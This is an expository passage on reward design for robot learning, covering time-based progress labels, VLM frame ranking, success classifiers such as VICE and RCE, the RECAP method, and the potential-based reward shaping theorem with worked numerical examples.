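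Their policies learned without any reward from the simulator, but had 1.5 million steps to do it. PROGRESSOR did less well in TimeRewarder's shorter test. Adding reversed examples to its training improved the results for opening a drawer and closing a window, but left it well behind on basketball and pushing with a stick. The improvements support the idea that a model needs to see progress being undone, though the evidence is weaker because the developers of a rival method ran the comparison.

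### The demonstrator's speed

Temporal distance depends on how fast the demonstrator works. Dividing by the length of the video corrects for differences in overall speed, but not for people slowing down at different points. Of the two people described earlier, one spent ten seconds on the drawer task before the grip and one second after it, and the other did the reverse. The grip therefore comes 0.91 of the way through one video and 0.09 of the way through the other. A network trained on both would do best, on average, by predicting 0.5 for the grip, which is wrong for both videos.

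The effect is large in practice. When a robot folds T-shirts, the time needed to flatten the shirt depends on how it lands on the table. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fully flattened shirt can have a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

The labels are also uninformative within a single video. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, point out that elapsed time rises by H/T over any H frames of a video with T frames. H frames of flattening a cloth therefore get the same increase as H frames of crumpling it again. A network can do better than its labels because it takes only images as input and averages over many videos. But it may also fit the differences between labels using irrelevant features, such as the texture of the cloth. Even a well-trained network gives more total reward for stages that took demonstrators longer, whether or not those stages matter more.

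Chen and colleagues address this by having people mark where each stage of the task begins and ends. SARM calculates the average share of the video that each stage takes, and gives the end of a stage the same label in every video. In the two drawer videos, gripping takes half the time on average, so SARM labels the completed grip 0.5 in both. Within a stage, the label still rises with elapsed time. Chen and colleagues used the resulting scores to weight each part of a demonstration when training a policy to copy it. The policy folded a flattened shirt in 83% of attempts, compared with 8% for plain copying, and a crumpled one in 67%, compared with 0%. These figures combine the effects of the labels and the weighting, so they do not show how much the labels contributed.

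Zhao and colleagues' method, UR-VC, corrects time labels without manual labeling. For each frame, it searches the other videos for similar images and averages their time labels, using at most one image from each video. In 150 recordings of a robot flattening and folding cloth, 98% of frames had a close match. At 13.4% of frames, the corrected labels fell noticeably over the next second or two, whereas raw time labels can only rise. However, UR-VC accepts only matches whose labels are within 0.3 of the original, so it handles local slips better than large differences in pace. For example, it cannot match two views of the same flattened shirt labeled 0.2 and 0.8.

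### One image at two distances

Aliasing occurs when the same image appears at two different points in one video. *TimeRewarder* gives the example of a hand that reaches towards a drawer, opens it, puts something inside and draws back. The camera image may be the same on the way in and on the way out. If the hand is 4 steps from the end on the way in and 1 step on the way out, a model given only the current frame predicts the average, 2.5, for both moments.

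| Moment | True steps remaining | Prediction from one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 |
| Hand on the way in | 4 | 2.5 |
| Drawer open | 3 | 3 |
| Object placed | 2 | 2 |
| Hand on the way out | 1 | 2.5 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 |

Opening the drawer appears to increase the distance from 2.5 to 3, so a robot rewarded for reducing the distance would be penalized 0.5 for a correct movement. More data would not correct this, because 2.5 is the best single prediction for that image.

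A short history of frames does help. The image of the hand comes after the starting position on the way in and after a placed object on the way out, so a model that also sees the previous frame can predict 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. TimeRewarder suggests this extension but doesn't test it. The history has to reach back far enough to include something that differs. In the task of lifting a block exactly three times, it would have to include the earlier lifts.

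A longer history also lets the model estimate progress by counting frames, if it receives every frame since the start. SARM guards against this by marking only the position of the first frame, so the model cannot read off the elapsed time.

### Shuffling the frames

A VLM that receives a whole video and estimates how complete the task is at each frame can take the same shortcut. It can be right about any successful demonstration by giving each frame a higher number than the one before, without using the images. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that Gemini-1.5-Pro did almost exactly this when given frames in order, producing similar rising estimates for successful and failed attempts.

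Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives a VLM a description of the task and 30 shuffled frames, and the VLM estimates a completion percentage for each frame. The VLM can see its earlier estimates, which helps keep them consistent. GVL leaves the true first frame at the start because many videos would look just as plausible played backwards. With shuffling, the VLM often failed to recover the order of frames from unsuccessful attempts, so its scores could help distinguish these attempts from successful ones.

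Ma and colleagues measured how well the scores matched the real order using Spearman correlation. This replaces two lists of numbers with their ranks and measures how closely the ranks agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a VLM gives five frames, listed here in their true order, scores of 10, 20, 90, 30 and 95. Their ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, so two frames are out by one place and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Scores of 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 would give the same result, because only the order counts.

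On RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations, GVL's average correlation was 0.74. It was −0.08 when the VLM scored one frame at a time. Results were weaker on 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress. The median correlation there was 0.12, rising to 0.37 when the VLM first saw one worked example. Ma and colleagues then used the scores to weight the demonstrations a robot copied. The success rate rose on four of seven real tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two. In one of the two that fell, opening a drawer, the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, compared with 6 with plain copying. Ma and colleagues blame the overhead camera, which did not show the drawer's movement clearly enough.

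GVL's performance depends heavily on the VLM it uses. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) ran GVL on 33 robot datasets with newer models. The average correlation was 0.57 with Gemini-2.5-Pro, 0.22 with Qwen3-VL-8B and −0.02 with Molmo2-8B; the last two are open models. They suspected that the open models understood the videos but were bad at expressing progress as numbers. Their alternative, TOPReward, shows the VLM the video up to a given moment, states that the robot completes the task, and reads off the probability that the model's next word is "True". This raised the correlation with Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.87. With Gemini, TOPReward did worse than GVL, at 0.43, possibly because Gemini's interface forces the question into a chat format.

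TOPReward keeps the frames in order but scores each moment in a separate query, so the model cannot continue a rising list of scores. The clip's length might still reveal how much time has passed, although Chen and colleagues report that elapsed time alone does not explain the scores.

### Training a model to sort frames

GVL uses a VLM without further training, whereas Maksyuta and colleagues' Rank-Then-Act trains one to order shuffled frames. The model receives a short clip of expert play with the first frame in place and the rest shuffled. It describes and ranks each shuffled frame, and its reward is the Spearman correlation between those ranks and the true order. An answer in the wrong format receives a reward of −1. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers for each clip and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

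The correlation cannot exceed 1, so training has a definite best result, which frame ranking lacks. In both methods, the labels ignore the size of the gaps and the demonstrator's pace.

Maksyuta and colleagues trained each scorer on one level of Catrap and tested it on the others. The table shows some of the correlations between predicted and true order, and the average over all eight levels.

| Training videos | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Average of eight levels |
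|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Level 4 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Level 8 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| All eight levels | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 70 YouTube videos of Game Boy play | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

What the scorers learn carries over to other levels, but unevenly. Every scorer did fairly well on level 1, the simplest, and most did badly on level 8. Maksyuta and colleagues conclude that training on all levels together transfers best. The averages do not really support this, since the scorer trained on level 4 alone did about as well.

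They then froze the scorer and trained agents with it, using the correlation over the last 15 steps as the only reward. The next table compares the earlier Catrap results with those of other methods and adds results for the opening of Kirby, a longer platform game. VLM-RM is one of the methods that use CLIP's score as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
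| GVL (a VLM without the ranking training) | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| VLM-RM | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Rank2Reward | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.13 | Not tested |
| Success signal only | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Rank-Then-Act | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Rank-Then-Act, scorer trained on Meta-World videos | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Rank-Then-Act, scorer trained on sofa-assembly videos | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

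Rank-Then-Act outperformed the other video-based methods on every game, but a plain success signal worked far better on Kirby. GVL with a much newer Gemini model did no better than the untrained VLM on any of these games, so the ranking training appears to matter more than the strength of the model.

The last two rows are the most surprising. A scorer trained on videos of a simulated robot arm produced agents at least as good as those trained with a scorer that had seen Catrap. The differences may be noise, since results vary widely between runs and the robot-video row comes from only three. Even so, the scorer is very unlikely to have learned the puzzle's aims from videos of a robot arm. It may instead have learned to recognise steady, orderly change, which is a good guide on levels where steady movement usually means progress, but a poor one when a player moves steadily into a dead end.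 In one example from the paper, a scorer trained on a different level gave such a run a high score of 0.66.

Rank-Then-Act also had mixed results on robot tasks. With rewards based on ranking alone, it beat Rank2Reward on a simple maze and on the Meta-World tasks. Adding a GAIL-style discriminator improved the Meta-World results for both methods. With equal computing time, Rank-Then-Act did better than Rank2Reward at opening a door, closing a door and reaching, about as well at opening a drawer, and somewhat worse at pressing a button and hammering. Rank-Then-Act used one scorer for all of these tasks, while Rank2Reward needed a separate model for each.

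## Binary success signals

TimeRewarder paired its learned reward with a success signal. The term "success signal" covers several different things, which go wrong in different ways.

### Four kinds of success signal

A true indicator comes from a simulator or a sensor, such as a switch that closes once the drawer is 36 centimetres open. Outside simulation, it often measures a proxy for the goal. In *SERL*, a software package for training real robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the gripper's position to judge whether a component was in its circuit board. This works as long as the gripper holds the component rigidly, but if the component slips, the gripper can reach the right position without inserting it.

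A person can also supply the signal by labelling a single image or a whole attempt. A label on a whole attempt can cover things that the last image doesn't show, such as whether the robot dropped something before it put a cup of espresso on the counter.

The third kind is a set of example images that show the finished task. They are easy to collect, since a person can open the drawer by hand and photograph it. But examples of success don't determine how likely a given state is to count as a success. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, explain why using Bayes' rule:

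p(success | s) = p(s | success) · p(success) / p(s)

The examples show how often each state s appears among successes, but not p(s), which is how often the person reached that state, whether or not it counted as a success. Suppose 20 of the example photographs show the drawer open by 36 centimetres. That position counted as a success every time if the person left the drawer there 20 times, but only half the time if they left it there 40 times. The photographs would be the same in both cases.

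Any method that learns from examples therefore needs an assumption about p(s). The usual assumption, often unstated, is that the person visits each state as often as the robot does. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a person who tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. Dividing by how often the robot visits each state makes the high shelf look more successful than the low one, although the high shelf may be much harder for the robot to reach.

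Finally, a learned classifier can replace any of these. It estimates the probability of success in unlabelled images, but can be wrong about images unlike its training data. Demonstration videos can supply that data. In *Learning Multimodal Contact-Rich Skills from Demonstrations Without Reward Engineering*, Balakuntala, Kaur and colleagues (2021) detected when a demonstrator's hand started or stopped touching an object. They treated the first such moment as the start of the task and the later ones as examples of success. They used frames from the first 30% of each video as examples of failure, but none of these shows a near miss. A robot trained with the resulting classifier succeeded in all its attempts at writing and peeling, and in 80% of its attempts at cleaning.

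### Why the reward is a logarithm

A classifier's probability can serve directly as a reward, but many systems use its logarithm. The logarithm comes from control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) used this approach to derive VICE, the goal-classifier method, in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*.

At each step t, an event eₜ either happens or does not, with a probability that depends on the state and action. For the drawer, the event is that the drawer is open. Take an agent that acts at random, and ask which of its trajectories are likely given that the event happened at every step. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

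p(s₁) · ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ)

where ∏ means multiplying over all steps. The starting state and the way the world responds to actions are outside the agent's control. What remains is a product of event probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

log p(e₁ = 1 | s₁, a₁) + log p(e₂ = 1 | s₂, a₂) + …

This has the same form as a return without discounting, so the reward for each step is log p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ). Fu and colleagues then look for the policy π whose trajectories come closest to this distribution, which turns out to be the one that maximises the expected value of

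Σ [log p(eₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The second term is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, so it encourages the policy to keep its actions varied.

This search may change only the probabilities of actions, not the probabilities of their outcomes. Otherwise, risky actions would look better than they are. For example, if a hard tug opens the drawer 60% of the time, conditioning on the drawer having opened would raise that probability to 100%.

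The logarithm of the success probability is 0 when success is certain, −0.69 at a probability of 0.5, −4.6 at 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001. Going from 0.0001 to 0.01 therefore raises the reward more than six times as much as going from 0.5 to 1. This can guide an agent that is still far from the goal, if the classifier's very small probabilities track progress. A true indicator provides no such guidance, because every unfinished state has probability 0 and a reward of minus infinity.

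It may seem odd to require an open drawer at every step, when the task is to open it once. Fu and colleagues call this the ALL query, and suggest it for tasks like balancing on a unicycle. For tasks with an end point, they derive an ANY query, which requires the event at least once. It replaces the sum with a calculation that runs backwards from the last step:

Qₜ = log(pₜ + (1 − pₜ) · exp Qₜ₊₁)

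Here pₜ is the event probability at step t, and exp Qₜ is the probability that the event happens at step t or later. The two queries can rank the same attempts differently.

| Event probability at each of three steps | Probability of the event at every step | Probability of the event at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.919 |

In a simulated task where an arm throws a block at a target, the block came within 0.25 of the target at its closest with the ANY query, compared with 0.36 with the ALL query. The average distance was about the same for both queries. Fu and colleagues set the event probabilities by hand for this test. When they instead learned the probabilities from examples, the choice of query made little difference.

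The ANY query can also overestimate the probability of success when its inputs come from a classifier, because it treats the scores at different time steps as independent. If the robot stays for ten steps in a state that the classifier scores at 0.5, the formula gives a 99.9% probability of success, even though ten scores of the same state provide no more evidence than one.

### How VICE trains its classifier

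The simplest approach is to train a classifier once, on success images and on states that a random policy reaches, and then use it as the reward. This often fails, because a policy that maximises the classifier's output can find states that are unlike anything in the training data and that the classifier wrongly scores as successes.

VICE keeps training the classifier while the policy learns. After each round of practice, it trains a discriminator with the success examples as positives and the policy's own states and actions as negatives. If the policy has found a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that state becomes a negative example and its score falls. The policy then trains on the updated reward.

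The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s))

The policy's probability for the action, π(a | s), is already known, so training the discriminator adjusts only p(s, a), which represents the event probability up to a constant factor. If p is 0.8 for some action and the policy takes that action 20% of the time, the discriminator's output is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8. If the policy improves and takes the action 80% of the time, the output should fall to 0.5, but p is still 0.8. Accounting for the policy's action probabilities separately is meant to leave a reward that depends only on the task. In theory, log p converges to the log-probability of the event.

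Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a plain classifier and with a true indicator, which gave a reward of 1 inside a goal region and 0 outside it. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs with the ALL query.

| Task | Success examples | Plain classifier | VICE | True indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a spot 3 metres away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
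| Pushing an object with an arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With a plain classifier, the walking robot made little progress. VICE beat even the true success indicator on the two harder tasks. This is plausible because the true indicator is a sparse reward, whereas a learned probability can rise as the robot approaches the goal. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written dense reward based on the object's position.

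### Successes labelled as failures

VICE labels every state the policy reaches as a negative, including successful states. This seems like it should ruin the reward as soon as the policy starts to succeed.

A simplified discriminator that looks only at states shows why it need not. Suppose every success example shows an open drawer, a fraction q of the policy's states also show one, and training uses equal numbers of positives and negatives. The best output for an open drawer is then

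D = 1/(1 + q)

The best output for an open drawer is 0.99 when the drawer is open in 1% of the policy's states, 0.67 at 50%, and 0.5 at 100%. The best output for a closed drawer is always 0, because a closed drawer never appears among the positives. The score for success falls as the policy improves, but stays above the score for failure.

One remaining problem is that the reward depends on how often the policy succeeds as well as on the task. VICE's discriminator divides out how often the policy takes an action in a given state, but not how often it reaches that state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this biases their negative examples, so VICE recovers the true event probability only approximately.

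The second problem is more serious in practice. The argument above requires the policy's successes to look like the examples. If all the examples show the drawer open by 40 centimetres and the policy opens it by 37, images of that success appear only among the negatives, and the discriminator learns to reject them. With few examples, a neural network can memorise them and reject everything the robot does. VICE therefore needs many examples, up to 10,000 for the pushing task.

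### Asking about the highest-rated states

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced the number of examples needed by having a person label selected images while the robot practised. At fixed intervals, their method selects the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last query, and a person judges whether it shows the finished task. If it does, the image is added to the success examples. Otherwise, it stays among the negatives.

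Singh and colleagues found that asking about the examples a classifier is least sure of, the usual approach in active learning, worked poorly. The policy is trained to reach states with high scores, so the errors that matter most are failures that the classifier rates as successes, which are among the highest-rated images. Asking about those images catches these errors and also finds new kinds of success, which addresses the problem of the drawer open by 37 centimetres.

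The combined method is called VICE-RAQ (RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries). It also reuses data from earlier attempts, which makes it fast enough for a real robot. Singh and colleagues tested it on three tasks with a robot arm that received only camera images, starting from 80 success images per task. The table compares it with each of its two parts alone and with a plain classifier, over ten trials per task.

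| Task | Questions | Robot time | VICE-RAQ | Questions only | VICE only | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

With only ten trials per test, a policy that works 75% of the time would still succeed in all ten in about one test out of 18. But the difference from the plain classifier is too large and consistent to be luck, and simulated versions of similar tasks, with five runs each and only ten success images, gave the same ranking. In a simulated door-opening task, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success, while training with a true success indicator failed in all but one run.

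Some of this may come from smoothing. A neural network often switches abruptly between confident answers, which gives a policy no more guidance than a yes or no. Singh and colleagues therefore also trained the classifier on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion, so a mix of 30% success and 70% failure has the label 0.3. This improved performance a lot on two of the three simulated tasks and slightly hurt it on the third.

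The shelf in the bookshelf task had more than one empty slot, and a book in any of them counted as a success. A reward based on distance to one goal image would be highest for the slot in that image, even if the robot started next to another one. The classifier could give all the slots high scores because its examples showed books in different slots, and the trained robot usually chose the nearest. If all 80 images had shown the same slot, the classifier might not have given the others high scores until a person labelled an image of one as a success.

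### Classifiers in current use

VICE and VICE-RAQ are now mostly of historical interest, at least for training single tasks on real robots. SERL includes VICE as an option, but its three main experiments did not use it. The circuit-board task used the gripper's position to determine success, while the other two, routing a cable into a clip and moving an object between bins, used plain binary classifiers. The robot succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on each task. Training took 31 minutes for the cable task and 105 minutes for the bin task, which used two policies, one to move the object and one to put it back.

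Plain classifiers failed completely in the 2019 experiments but worked in SERL. One likely reason is that SERL starts from 20 demonstrations in which a person steers the robot, and keeps using them throughout training, so the policy has less need to explore states absent from the classifier's training data. SERL also used a better learning algorithm and different tasks, and no experiment separates these explanations.

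*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, September 2026) shows the care that now goes into the classifier's training data. The paper mainly studies a new way for people to guide a robot arm by hand, but it also describes its reward in detail. Johannsmeier and Narang trained a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, including inserting a memory module into a computer's mainboard. An operator steered the robot and held down a button whenever the task was complete, which labelled about 1,500 images as successes and 3,000 as failures. Many of the failures were deliberate near misses, such as a module only partly inserted, seated unevenly or touching the wrong slot.

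The classifier does not change once policy training starts. The reward is 1 if the classifier's output is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. With this guidance method, the policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials. The memory module's result is an average over five training runs, and the others come from one run each.

Thresholding removes the main advantage of the logarithm, which is that the reward rises with the classifier's output even below the threshold. If a movement raises that output from 0.1 to 0.6, the log-probability rises from −2.3 to −0.5, but the thresholded reward stays at 0. Demonstrations and corrections from the operator make up for this by showing the policy how to reach the goal. The benefit of the threshold is that the policy gets no reward for states that the classifier scores as only moderately likely to be successes.

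False positives are a serious problem because the classifier scores every frame. A peg insertion attempt lasts up to 150 steps. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of failed frames, independently of each other, a failed 150-step attempt would have a 78% chance of earning a reward at some point. Errors in real video are not independent, but 99% accuracy on individual images may still not be enough. This risk helps explain why the classifier uses a high threshold and why its training data includes near misses.

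### From examples of success to values

All these rewards score the present moment, but the actions that decide the outcome may come much earlier. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, gives the example of a robot that fails to fit a portafilter, the handled part that holds the ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The robot may have failed because it picked up the portafilter at the wrong angle long before. Working out which actions caused a result is called credit assignment, and the usual tool for it is a value function.

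Eysenbach and colleagues learn one directly from success examples, without a separate reward. Their method is called recursive classification of examples (RCE). It trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether an action will lead to success in the future, and weights the training data so that the ratio R = C/(1 − C) is the discounted probability of future success. For the correct classifier, this ratio satisfies

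R(sₜ, aₜ) = (1 − γ) · p(success | sₜ) + γ · average of R(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

If the drawer stays open once opened, R is 1 from then on and γⁿ when the policy is n steps from opening it. This matches the discounted value of a single reward of 1 at success.

Nobody knows p(success | s), so the training data has to replace it. Success examples have the label 1, with a weight of 1 − γ. Each state from the robot's own practice has a label that depends on the prediction for the next step. If the ratio there is w, the label is

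γw/(1 + γw)

and the weight is 1 + γw. For the step just before the drawer opens, w is 1, so the label is 0.497 and R is 0.99. If the next step has no prospect of success, w and the label are both 0. Over many updates, the effect of the success examples spreads backwards to earlier and earlier states. This also avoids VICE's awkward labels, since a successful state from the robot's own practice has a label near 0.5 instead of 0 once the classifier recognises it.

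In seven simulated tasks, with 200 success examples each, RCE outperformed VICE and several other methods that learn from examples. It made progress on tasks such as hammering a nail, where none of the others made any. But the policies in these tests received measurements of the scene, and RCE struggled with image versions of tasks this difficult. Its predictions were also poorly calibrated, so they work better for comparing actions than as probabilities of success.

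RCE also failed when the examples were whole expert demonstrations. Its examples are supposed to show the finished task, and most frames of a demonstration do not. For the drawer task, the examples should therefore include only the video frames in which the drawer is open.

### One label for a whole attempt

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses even less information, a single label for each attempt. A person judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the paper's method, RECAP, derives the reward from that label. RECAP improves a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands.

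| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Last step of a successful attempt | 0 |
| Last step of a failed attempt | −C |
| Every other step | −1 |

Each step scores −1, and a failed attempt also receives a penalty of C, a large constant. The total from any frame of a successful attempt to the end is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. C has to be large enough that failing quickly never scores better than succeeding slowly. For example, C = 300 is too small if attempts can last 500 steps, because a failure after 100 steps would score −400 and a success after 500 steps would score −500.

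These totals label every frame for training a second network, the value function, which learns to predict them from the images and the instruction. Amin and colleagues use each task's maximum attempt length to rescale the totals to between −1 and 0. Like TimeRewarder's network, the value function predicts a probability for each of a set of bins, here 201.

Frame labels are crude, because every frame of a failed attempt has a low label, including the frames before anything went wrong. Averaging over many attempts solves this. Suppose attempts score −0.3 from the grip onward if they succeed and −1 if they fail. If 90% of attempts succeed after a good grip, the value there is −0.37. If 20% succeed after a bad grip, it is −0.86. The frames before the grip are common to both kinds of attempt, so their value is in between. The value therefore falls when the robot takes a bad grip, even though nobody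 labelled that moment and the failure came much later. This works only if the data contains both outcomes and the bad grip is visible to the cameras.

RECAP then measures each action by its advantage, which is the reward over the next few steps plus the change in value. If 50 steps bring the robot 50 steps closer to success, the reward and the change in value cancel out and the advantage is 0. If they bring it 80 steps closer, the advantage is 30. The robot model trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with a short text attached to each action to show whether its advantage is above a threshold. In use, the model always receives the positive text, so it produces the kind of action associated with good results. People can also correct the robot by taking over during an attempt, and RECAP marks all their corrections as positive.

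Amin and colleagues applied RECAP to folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of each task. One model made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

These results combine the effects of the success labels, the human corrections and the extra practice. Two experiments in the updated paper, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), better isolate the effect of the labels because they used no corrections. In the first, two practice rounds of 300 attempts each at folding T-shirts and shorts raised successes per hour by 50%. In the second, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up, and it started in a position from which the earlier model often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot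 succeeded 97% of the time.

The collar experiment also shows that a yes-or-no label can reflect more than one criterion. Labellers judged several aspects of quality, such as the neatness of a fold or damage to a box, and these judgments were combined into one answer. Each task also had a time limit, such as 200 seconds for an espresso. The label covers all of this without code to measure a collar or a crease, but someone has to judge every attempt. Amin and colleagues list the reliance on human labelling among the system's main limitations, along with the need for people to reset the scene between attempts.

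## Turning a score into a reward that a policy can maximise

RECAP, the method behind the espresso robot, evaluates an action by how much the value rises rather than how high it already is. Every progress score requires the same choice between change and level, because even a perfectly accurate score can make a bad reward.

### When waiting pays

For example, a score might be 0 when a drawer is closed and rise to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as a competent robot opens it in four steps. The episode ends when the drawer is open or after 20 steps, whichever comes first.

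If the reward at each step is the score itself, a robot that finishes in four steps collects 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5, while one that reaches 0.75 and stays there collects 0.25 + 0.5 + 18 × 0.75 = 14.25. A policy that could keep track of time would collect slightly more, 14.5, by opening the drawer on the very last step. Discounting at 0.99 barely helps, since waiting still collects 12.9 and finishing 2.5. With no time limit, waiting for ever beats finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.25.

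The table compares this reward with two alternatives: the change in the score since the previous step and the score's logarithm. It also includes a robot that reaches a score of 0.25 and then triggers an emergency stop, which ends the episode.

| Reward at each step | Finishes in four steps | Waits at 0.75 | Emergency stop after one step | Finishes in four steps, but the episode runs on to step 20 |
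|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.5 | 14.25 | 0.25 | 18.5 |
| Change in score | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Logarithm of score | −2.4 | −7.3 | −1.4 | −2.4 |

Using the score as the reward works if the episode continues after success, because the robot then receives 1 per step for holding the drawer open. The same reward can therefore succeed in one simulator and fail in another that ends the episode at success.

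The logarithm has the opposite bias. Every step short of success gets a negative reward, so the robot hurries, but it also gains from any early ending. The emergency stop scores −1.4, which is higher than the score for opening the drawer. Whenever behaviour affects episode length, positive rewards favour long episodes and negative rewards favour short ones.

Only the change in score ranks the outcomes correctly in every column. The intermediate scores cancel, which leaves the last score minus the first.

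### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this cancellation into a theorem in 1999. (Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*.) They start from a task reward r that already expresses what the designer wants, and add a term based on a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number. For a step from state s to state s′, Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, states the added term as

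F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, any policy that is best for r + F is also best for r. Φ can be any function of the state, even a badly wrong one, but γ must be the agent's own discount factor. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the task must also either go on for ever or end in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. If the task goes on for ever, γ must be below 1 and Φ must be bounded. If it ends in an absorbing state, that state must have a potential of 0.

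The proof adds up the discounted shaping terms. Over three steps they are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything between the first and last states disappears. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Over n steps, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, the return with shaping is

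G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The policy does not affect the starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for all policies. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to 0 as n grows, or is 0 if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. This leaves the original return plus a constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. The sum telescopes for any sequence of numbers, so the argument still holds if the progress score also depends on the last few frames.

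Telescoping also prevents an agent from accumulating shaping reward by going in circles. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was supposed to learn to cycle towards a goal but instead rode in a loop, collecting its shaping reward repeatedly. With a potential, the loop would earn no net shaping reward, because the agent would lose on the way back what it gained on the way out.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that potential-based shaping is the only form of shaping guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when the designer knows nothing about the task's rewards and dynamics.

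### The end of the episode

The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that, in practice, an episode can stop in a state with any potential, and the leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) then acts as an extra reward for stopping there. The standard remedy, from Grześ (2017), sets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode. Müller and Kudenko do this whether the episode ends in success or at a time limit.

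In the drawer example, suppose Φ is the progress score, there is no discounting, and success adds a reward of 1. The robot that finishes earns 0.25 on each of the first three steps. On the fourth, it receives 1 for success and loses its potential of 0.75, for a net reward of 0.25 and a total of 1. The robot that waits earns the same 0.75 over the first three steps, earns nothing for the next 16, and loses 0.75 when time runs out. Its total is 0, the same as it would have earned from the success reward alone.

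Without the success reward, both robots would total 0, and so would every other policy, because shaping doesn't change the original returns, which are all 0. This is the all-zero reward from inverse reinforcement learning again. Müller and Kudenko conclude that the incentive to finish has to come from the task reward, since shaping cannot create it.

In the first table, the change in score favoured finishing even without a success reward, but only because it broke the condition on the final state. The leftover Φ(sₙ) is then the whole reward, so the robot is in effect graded on its last frame. This is reasonable if only a finished task gets the highest score. If a nearly open drawer also scores 1, the robot gains no reward by opening it further. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* deliberately keeps the leftover term, giving up the guarantee in exchange for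 faster learning.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem covers the best policy but not how long an agent takes to find it. Wiewiora proved that, for a common family of algorithms, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial estimates of its future return. Shaping can therefore speed up learning, or slow it down if the potential is bad.

The ideal potential is the true value function. Müller and Kudenko point out that the shaped reward is then 0 for every best action and negative for every other, so the agent can recognise a mistake on the next step. But even this potential can fail, as they found in a 25-by-25 grid where an agent had to cross from one corner to the other. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were 0, but when they were 1 or −1 it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

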